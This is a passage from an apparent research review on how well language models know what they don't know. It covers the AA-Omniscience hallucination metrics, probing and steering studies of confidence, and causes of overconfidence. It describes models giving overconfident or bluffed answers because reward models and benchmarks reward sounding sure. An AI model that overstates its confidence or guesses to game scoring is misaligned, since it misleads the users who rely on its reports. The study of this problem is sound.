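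The comparison is also better evidence of self-knowledge than the tie between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it attempted. If it had chosen which questions to decline at random, it would have scored about the same on the full set, nearly twice o4-mini's score. That is unlikely for a small model. More probably, the two models could answer about the same number of questions correctly, and gpt-5-thinking-mini mostly declined ones it would have got wrong. On that assumption, attempting another 51% of the questions raised o4-mini's share of right answers by only two percentage points.

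This still doesn't show that o4-mini lacks the same signal. It may be just as able to tell which answers are likely to be right, but answer regardless. Results on SimpleQA Verified were similar for a comparable pair of models. GPT-5 Mini's attempt rate was 56 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, but its share of questions answered correctly was only about six points lower.

### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

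*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that includes a penalty in its main score. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version of the test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. One question is which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Another requires the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8).

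OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from published sources, then revised them and removed ambiguous ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording may favour models from the same family. They also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough, so low scores partly reflect how the questions were selected, as on SimpleQA.

The prompt tells the model to say so if it doesn't know the answer, and adds that this is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. "25" for the coal question is partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough. The Omniscience Index is

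100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

This is Wei and colleagues' score with *p* = 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. The prompt doesn't state this threshold. A model that interpreted the warning as "answer only if 80% sure" would decline many questions where answering would raise its expected score.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". Researchers use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact, so readers might expect the rate to be the share of answers that are wrong. It is actually

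incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator is every question the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. The rate therefore measures only how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

At the launch in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a rate of 81%. But an answer from either model was about equally likely to be wrong. Haiku got only 16% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 26% of the other 84%, or about 22% of all questions. Leaving out partial answers, about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and about 49% wrong, so about 56% of its answers were wrong.

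A low hallucination rate also doesn't prove that a model can predict its own errors. A model that answers every question and gets 60% right has a rate of 100%, because it gives a wrong answer to every question it doesn't get right. If it declined half the questions at random, it would get 30% right and 20% wrong, and its rate would fall to 29% (20/70). It would be no better at predicting its errors, and its index would fall from 20 to 10.

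Jackson and colleagues point out that the index has its own weakness. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models at launch. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. The researchers suggest that a later version could halve the penalty.

### Did knowledge or caution raise the scores?

Only three models scored above zero at launch, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Among open-weight models, larger ones generally got more questions right, but they were not consistently less likely to answer wrongly when they didn't know. OpenAI's post explains why recognizing what it doesn't know might be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one that knows some has to judge each answer separately.

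The table shows results for some prominent models over the next year. For each model, Artificial Analysis published two of the three figures for accuracy, hallucination rate and index. The rest are calculated from those, so they may be off by a point or two. The last column excludes partial answers.

| Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index | Share of answers that were wrong |
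|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 54% | 41% | 88% | 13 | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | October 2026, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 24% |
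| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 7% |

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro's leading score came mainly from higher accuracy. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model that Artificial Analysis had tested, but its index of 20 was lower than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26). By September, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* standings with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. That one-point gap is about the size of the sampling error with 6,000 questions.

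Higher accuracy can explain most of this rise without any improvement in self-knowledge. If GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same 81% hallucination rate as GPT-5, their accuracy would have given them indices of about 22 and 40. They actually scored 20 and 43. The most accurate models of September 2026 gave fewer wrong answers than those of 2025 mainly because they could answer more questions correctly. When they didn't get a question right, they still usually gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer.

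Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is an exception to this pattern. It leads the latest standings, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which began in October 2026. This version drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it and its results aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Carbon got fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.1 but made about a fifth as many errors, and its index was eight points higher.

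Carbon can't have chosen at random which questions to decline. About 93% of its answers were right, so if it had declined at random, it would have known about 93% of all the answers, but no model on the list got more than 68% right. If Carbon would also have got 68% right by answering everything, it would have been right on only about a quarter of the questions it didn't answer fully. It would then have separated what it knew from what it didn't far better than GPT-4o did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, although the two tests used different questions and formats.

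Memorisation of the questions probably doesn't explain the scores in general. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original set and kept the rest private. Across the 86 models tested when v1.1 began, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on v1.1, at 4%. Its index is below the 46 scored by third-placed Claude Fable 5.1, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right. It may know less than Carbon, or it may know as much and require more confidence before it answers. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the older version, at 1%. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer, and it may have declined many that it could.

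## Do models have a better sense of their accuracy than they report?

A model may have a good internal signal of when it is right and still state confidence percentages that don't match its accuracy. On SimpleQA, for example, how often o1-preview gave an answer when asked the same question repeatedly matched its accuracy much better than its stated confidence did. Researchers have looked for such signals by training models to predict their own success and by examining models' internal activity as they process questions. They have found information about accuracy that the stated percentages leave out, but how much they find depends heavily on the questions.

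### Training models to predict their own success

In an early Anthropic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, using two measures. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true or false. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it proposes an answer, of the probability that it will answer a question correctly.

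P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20. The examples improved AUROC less, so the models could already separate their right answers from their wrong ones to some extent, and the examples mainly brought the probabilities closer to the models' actual accuracy. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

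Models judged their own answers less accurately than those of smaller models. They did better when shown five of their attempts at a question before being asked about one of them, which also shows how often the model gives each answer. When the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

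To train P(IK), the researchers had each model answer every TriviaQA question 30 times. For example, if a model answered a question correctly 20 times, they added that question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They attached an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the label from the question alone. On new TriviaQA questions, the largest model's predictions were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

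These predictions transferred only partly to other tasks. The table compares two versions of the largest model, one trained on trivia alone and the other on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and Python. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
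| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada (completing a story) | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (simple maths problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model was good at separating the arithmetic problems it could solve from those it couldn't, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as when it was also trained on arithmetic. On Lambada, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%.

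P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing the answer. This rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had included no such articles.

A model could do well on these tests by learning which questions are hard for every model, without any insight into its own knowledge. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text, and compared their predictions on TriviaQA questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average predicted chance of being correct was 46% on the questions that only it got right, and 41% on those that only model B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on the questions that only it got right and 41%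 on those that only model A got right. The predictions therefore contained some information specific to each model, but the differences of five and seven points are small, so much of what P(IK) measures is probably general difficulty.

Neither measure is a percentage that a user would see. The researchers tried training models to state P(IK) as a percentage, but they saw no major gains in early experiments, so they kept the separate output. They also ran a quick test on an assistant trained from the base models with reinforcement learning. Its calibration looked very poor, but flattening all its probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this.

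### How probes and steering work

Each layer of a language model represents every token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts something from these numbers. To build a probe for accuracy, researchers ask a model many questions, grade its answers, and find the weights that best predict which answers are right. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about accuracy. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving the activations in that direction raises the probe's prediction.

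A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information. To test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, researchers can steer the model by adding numbers to its activations while it runs, which moves them along that direction. If the model's replies change as expected, the direction affects its behaviour.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, applied both methods to three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Their questions came from TriviaQA, MMLU (general knowledge), MATH (maths problems) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

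The researchers had the models attempt each question 50 times and trained one probe to predict the share of right answers. The prompt for this probe did not mention confidence. They trained another probe to predict the percentage a model would state if asked how likely it was to answer correctly, without being allowed to answer. On new questions, the probes for the base version of Qwen2.5 explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

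Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For the two Qwen2.5 probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that stated confidence is poor because models fail to express the information they have about their accuracy, not because they lack it.

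The angle alone is weaker evidence than it may seem, because activations consist of thousands of numbers, and in a space that large almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Probes with perpendicular weights can also make similar predictions if the activations they read tend to rise and fall together. So Miao and Ungar also compared sets of directions, and still found only weak correlations, the highest being 0.40. When they instead calculated the directions by subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values, the cosine similarity reached 0.26. This model's stated confidence therefore seems to reflect its accuracy, but only weakly.

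The result was worse when the model had to state its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, as in many tests. The two directions then partly opposed each other, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar think that reasoning about the problem interferes with the confidence report. But they asked for the confidence before the solution and read the activations before the model had written anything, so the interference can't come from written reasoning.

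To steer stated confidence, the researchers gave each model 11 versions of a prompt, urging caution in some and trust in its own reasoning in others. For each question, they averaged the model's activations when it stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%. Adding the resulting direction to Llama's activations raised its mean stated confidence on TriviaQA from 48% to 88%, and subtracting it lowered the mean to 18%.

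Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to decide how much to steer on each question. For example, if the probe predicted 30% accuracy, they chose the amount of steering that would bring stated confidence to about 30%. They published results for this correction only on MATH. In the table, the gap per question is the average difference between stated confidence and the share of 50 attempts that were right.

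| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Gap per question before | Gap per question after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 20.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 40.0 points | 9.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 36.9 points | 11.8 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, a wider range than the paper's claim of four to seven. The gap between confidence and accuracy on individual questions also shrank. Stating the same confidence for every question could make that gap as small only if accuracy varied little from question to question.

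The corrected percentages are the probe's estimates, stated by the model. They show that the activations contain useful information about accuracy and that researchers can adjust stated confidence to match it, but not that the model could do this on its own. Success on maths may also not carry over to factual recall. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on competition maths than on SimpleQA.

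### What makes a model decline?

Kumaran and colleagues looked for a signal that models act on. In the first two phases of their experiment, they gave models the four-option SimpleQA tests, first without and then with the option to decline. In the third, they steered one model's activations as it decided whether to answer, and in the fourth, they told the models the minimum confidence required to answer.

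In the first phase, the researchers measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen answer. These probabilities were far too high, so they flattened them to match accuracy on 1,000 other SimpleQA questions. This measure of GPT-4o's confidence was a much better predictor of which questions it declined than the questions' difficulty, their wording or the availability of related text on Wikipedia.

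Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 38.5%, half of GPT-4o's 77%. It got 41.6% of the questions right and 31.2% wrong, and declined 27.2%. About 57% of the answers it gave were right (the paper gives 60.5%, which doesn't fit these figures), hardly more than the 55.1% it got right when it had to answer every question. Assuming the option to decline didn't change which answers it chose, it would have got about half of the declined questions right.

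To test whether Gemma's confidence affects how often it declines to answer, the researchers found 25 questions on which it strongly preferred answering to declining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred answering. They took the difference between the model's average activations on the two groups and used that difference to steer it on 500 new questions. Gemma declined about 28% of these without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

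The researchers attribute about two-thirds of this effect to confidence shifting from declining to the four answers, and about a quarter to a change in how much confidence Gemma required. The first estimate is less informative than it sounds, because "confidence in declining" is the probability of choosing the fifth option, so moving probability from that option to the others reduces declining almost by definition.

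Steering also showed that this signal was only loosely tied to accuracy. As the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. About 51% of the extra answers were therefore right, so even when steering made Gemma very cautious, the questions it declined were only slightly harder for it than the ones it answered.

Probes of Gemma's activations just before it chose an answer predicted both its token probabilities and its stated confidence fairly well, but they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. Token probabilities did about as well, at 0.62, although the paper reports 0.81 for them on the questions used for the correction.

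In all four models, stated confidence, whether a percentage or a phrase, was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. But it helped predict which questions the models would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for token probability.

In the final phase, the models were told to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. This is close to the test of behavioural calibration that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but not at the right thresholds. A model that is 80% confident should answer until the threshold passes 80%, but GPT-4o was already as likely to decline as to answer at about 46%, Gemma at about 54%, and DeepSeek's model at about 76%. Raising the threshold by ten points improved the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers by only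 about one point.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. With the original instructions, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma decline most often at a threshold of 100%.

These results come from multiple-choice questions, which are easier than recall, and some of the wrong options were easy to reject. The wrong options for the question about the Frank Rosenblatt Award, for example, included "Golden Gate". The signal that Kumaran and colleagues steered may not exist when a user asks a question without options. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, Gemma's activations predicted almost nothing about its later confidence. P(IK), however, shows that a trained model can predict its success from an open question alone.

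### Familiar names and missing facts

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a more specific signal, which marks whether a name is familiar to the model. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out names in between. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into a few active features from a large set, to look for features that were active for only one of the two groups.

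They found features that worked across all four kinds of name, especially in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active for well-known names such as Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for made-up names such as "Michael Joordan", "Turquoise Submarine" and the film title *20 Angry Men*.

Strengthening the feature for unknown names made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the feature for known names had a smaller effect overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to answer a question about. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

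Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, but steering them also changed how the chat model behaved. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the chat model to use an existing signal when deciding whether to decline to answer.

The feature for unknown names also interferes with recall. Later parts of the model normally retrieve a fact by drawing on the activations at the name, and this feature reduces their attention to the name. The feature stays inactive when a name is familiar, so it neither interferes with recall nor encourages the model to decline. The model can then produce an answer of the right type, whether or not it has the fact.

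A model can recognise a name without knowing every fact about it. In this study, a name counted as known if the model gave at least two right answers about it. SimpleQA questions are often about obscure facts concerning well-known people and things, such as the exact date Carrie Underwood's *Cry Pretty* went gold. If recognising the singer's name makes a model more likely to answer, the model may give a date even though it never learned the right one.

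### When the push to decline is too weak

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, cite earlier research in which this kind of name recognition misfired and led to hallucinations. They study the next step, where a model chooses between answering and declining. They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, while others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

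Just before a model began its reply, the researchers compared the score of the most likely token for starting an answer with that of the most likely token for starting a phrase such as "I don't know". The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or decline 97.6% of the time. The difference between the scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

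To find which parts of each model affect whether it answers or declines, the researchers gave every component an adjustable strength. They trained the strengths to favour answering the answerable questions and declining the others, while also pushing all of them up in one run and down in another. The components whose strengths did not follow the push mattered for the decision, and they made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

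Amplifying the components that favoured declining by up to three times reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Switching off the components that favoured answering made the models answer more often, which doesn't fit the idea that the two groups simply work against each other. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the components that favoured answering also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

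A small classifier that read the components' outputs made the right choice 81.4% of the time, compared with about 69% for the models themselves. It also reduced refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore contained information they were not using. But the study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, the only kind of error possible on SimpleQA, so it doesn't show whether the same components are involved when a model names the wrong award winner.

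### Does the signal belong to the model or the probe?

Researchers train probes on graded answers, but a model doesn't have those grades when it answers a question. A probe might learn that a model usually gets exact dates wrong and predict a wrong answer whenever a question asks for one. It could do this even if the activations represented only the type of question, and not any judgement about the answer.

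Steering doesn't fully answer this objection, because Miao and Ungar steered only the direction for stated confidence. They read the direction for accuracy without changing it, so their experiments show that the accuracy signal exists, but not that the model uses it.

Answer frequency, or how often a model gives the same answer over repeated attempts, is stronger evidence in this respect because measuring it requires no training on right answers. In Matta and colleagues' SimpleQA test, it was also far better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's repeated answers to open factual questions can therefore indicate much more about its accuracy than the percentage it states. But a model that answers only once has no other attempts to compare, so it can report this signal only if its activations also reflect how much its answers would vary.

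Most of the evidence from steering and probing comes from fairly small open-weight models, because both methods require access to activations, so Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma and not GPT-4o. Some results suggest that the findings extend to larger models. Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation generally improved with size, up to 52 billion parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues' classifier also outperformed the decisions of two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. Neither result shows how much useful information the leading commercial models have but don't report.

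## Why do models overstate their confidence?

A full explanation of why a model states 95% confidence in a wrong answer has to cover both the error and the high percentage. Researchers have proposed causes in pretraining, post-training, benchmark scoring and the text people write, but some of these explain only the wrong answers.

### Why a calibrated base model still gives false answers

Developers train a base model by penalising it when it gives a low probability to the words that actually come next in a text. The penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose sentences of a certain kind end in one word 70% of the time and in another word 30% of the time. If the model gives the first word a probability of *q* and the second the rest, its average loss is

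−0.7 × ln *q* − 0.3 × ln(1 − *q*)

Suppose that one word follows a phrase 70% of the time and another follows it the other 30%. The training loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the word that appears. If the model gives the likelier word a probability of 0.9, its average loss is 0.76. The average is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives that word a probability of 0.7. Exaggerating the likelier word's probability therefore raises the loss, so training tends to bring the model's probabilities into line with the real frequencies.

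Kalai and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. They consider all the statements that the model gives more than a certain probability, and define δ as the gap between the total probability the model gives that group and the group's actual share of the text. If the model multiplied the group's probabilities by a factor *s* and then rescaled all its probabilities to add up to 1, the slope of its loss at *s* = 1 would have size δ. Whenever δ is above zero, a small change in *s* would lower the loss, so a flexible enough model should finish training with a small δ. A small δ is a weaker condition than a low ECE because δ is measured at only one threshold.

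A model that is calibrated in this sense must still make some errors. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test that is half true statements and half random false ones. The model passes a statement as true if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false replies. If V is the number of valid replies, then

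errors generated ≥ 2 × errors on the test − V/E − δ

A question about a person's birthday has 364 false dates as possible answers and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the training text always gives a date and the model cannot tell which date is right, the model misjudges half the test. If δ is also zero, it must give a false date at least 99.5% of the time.

A model can learn some birthdays from its training text but not others. Many texts mention Einstein's, while a little-known person's may appear only in one obituary. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. The share of items seen exactly once estimates how likely the next item is to be new, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. About 20% of further birthday questions would therefore concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text.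 Birthdays follow no pattern, so a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and a model that guessed on these questions would be wrong on about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all the questions.

The formal bound is a little lower and depends on N, the number of statements in the training data:

error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a billion statements and a δ of zero, this comes to about 19%. With a million, it is only about 8%.

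A base model could avoid hallucinating by writing "I don't know", but it would have to do so much more often than its training text does, which would raise its loss. An assistant doesn't have to match that text, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

The proof in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains why models give false answers, but not why they overstate their confidence in them. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday can give each date a probability of about 0.3% and still answer with one of them. If it added "I am 0.3% sure", its answer would almost certainly be wrong, but its stated confidence would be calibrated. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, but the proof doesn't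 imply that it would have claimed to be 95% certain of any of them.

### What changes in post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes an early comparison of a model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave both versions multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D with how often those options were right. The base model was well calibrated, but after reinforcement learning the probabilities matched its accuracy less closely. The comparison covers only one model and measures token probabilities, not stated percentages.

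*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) makes a similar comparison with six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It separates two changes that usually come together, instruction tuning and the chat template. Instruction tuning is the post-training that teaches a model to carry out requests, and the chat template is a format that divides a conversation into the user's messages and the assistant's.

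The questions came from MMLU. The researchers first measured the token probabilities of the four options. They then presented each option in turn as the answer and measured each model's confidence in three ways: P(True), a stated percentage and a verbal label from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the average ECE for the six models.

| Set-up | Token probabilities | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal label |
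|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Instruction-tuned, answer in the assistant's message | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Instruction-tuned, answer in the user's message | not tested | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but tripled the calibration error of the token probabilities. Adding the chat template increased that error only slightly further. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore call post-training the root cause of miscalibration.

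The results for stated percentages support a weaker conclusion. Post-training seems to have made these percentages worse, but it didn't create the problem, because the base models already had an ECE of 0.393, about two-thirds of the finished assistants' error. Only one option in four is right, so even stating 0% for every option would give an ECE of just 0.25. The base models must therefore have been overconfident at least some of the time. Base models are also poor at following requests, so part of their error may come from not using the percentage scale as intended.

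The comparison also can't show which part of post-training made calibration worse, because instruction tuning usually combines supervised training on example replies with training on people's preferences. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Xiao and colleagues (2025), that training a model to produce the reply people prefer may lead it to concentrate probability on one answer and leave too little for others that could be right.

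### Confidence in its own answers

The last two rows of the table differ in who appears to have given the answer. Moving the answer from the user's message to the assistant's raised average confidence by 18.1 points when it was stated as a percentage, and by 26.8 points when it was stated in verbal labels converted to numbers. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but depending on the measure, it added up to between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's message and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's.

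We would expect the opposite if the models were simply agreeing with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in that answer.

In ordinary use, that inference would be partly justified, because the answer a model chooses is more likely to be right than a random option. But in this experiment the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, so three-quarters of the model's "own" answers were wrong, and it would not have chosen most of them. The design therefore probably exaggerates how much this bias harms calibration. The researchers also asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the position of the answer may not account for the whole effect.

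The bias also appeared on an open-ended version of MMLU, where stated confidence was 16.5 percentage points higher for answers in the assistant's message. On the multiple-choice version, the effect ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3 30B, and it was 11.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

### Reward models that prefer confident replies

Many developers ask people which of two replies is better, then train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model scores confident replies higher whether or not they are right, the assistant may learn to sound confident.

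Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models prefer replies that state high confidence. They took pairs of replies from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added a confidence score out of 10 to each reply. The reward models consistently preferred a reply with a score of 7 to 10 over the same reply with a score of 0 to 3, even when it was the worse reply in its original pair. The data used to train reward models seldom includes confidence scores, so this preference may come from a more general preference for replies that sound sure.

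A later test found the same problem when confidence was expressed in words. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models answers that began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five preferred the direct wording when the answer was right, which is reasonable, but also when it was wrong. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

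Leng and colleagues tested whether assistants pick up this bias in training, which Fein and colleagues did not examine. They used a Llama model and a Mistral model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Both had already gone through supervised training, and the researchers trained them further in several ways with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows results for two of these methods, averaged over six sets of questions that the models answered without written reasoning. Confidence is again estimated as accuracy plus ECE.

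| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Supervised only | 51.5% | 0.426 | 94% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 95% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO with some requests for confidence | 53.8% | 0.459 | almost 100% | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | Supervised only | 55.2% | 0.396 | 95% | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary PPO | 55.7% | 0.401 | 96% | 0.54 |
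| Mistral 7B | PPO with some requests for confidence | 55.4% | 0.411 | 97% | 0.54 |

Leng and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that ordinary PPO worsened calibration. Across tests with and without written reasoning, Llama's expected calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, meaning its calibration improved. Its estimated confidence rose in all 12, by about one point on average, but its accuracy usually rose by more.

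But ordinary PPO was a weak test of the reward model's influence, because none of the training prompts asked for a confidence score. The version with requests for confidence used the same reward model but asked for a score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Llama's confidence then rose to almost 100%, and its AUROC fell nearly to chance. This is the most direct evidence here that a model can learn overconfidence from a reward model. The effect on Mistral was much smaller, with estimated confidence less than a point higher than after ordinary PPO.

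### Marks for guessing

Most benchmarks measure only accuracy, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is then never the best choice. If at least one of a finite number of possible answers must be right, at least one has a nonzero chance of being right, and therefore a higher expected score than declining. For example, guessing a random date for an unknown birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point.

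The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, a test of fixing software. Nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even so, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6. Language models also grade several of the other benchmarks, and they sometimes accept long wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing.

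The survey shows that developers have a reason to build models that guess, but not how much this has affected any particular model. It also covers only a small selection of tests. HELM, one of its sources, includes hundreds of others, and in some of these "I don't know" can be the right answer.

Right-or-wrong scoring also doesn't explain why the percentages are too high, because it rewards giving an answer and the score doesn't depend on any percentage that follows. If a model is asked who won the Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and wrongly names Geoffrey Hinton, it gets no points whether it adds "5% sure" or "95% sure". If it correctly names Michio Sugeno, it gets one point in either case.

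Kalai and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss the calibration errors published for Humanity's Last Exam. A model that stated 0% confidence in every answer would have no calibration error if all its answers were wrong, even though it would hallucinate every time. If all its answers were right, it would never hallucinate but would have the largest possible calibration error. Training a model to answer without hedging might still lead it to state higher percentages, but their argument doesn't establish this.

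### Do models copy the percentages people write?

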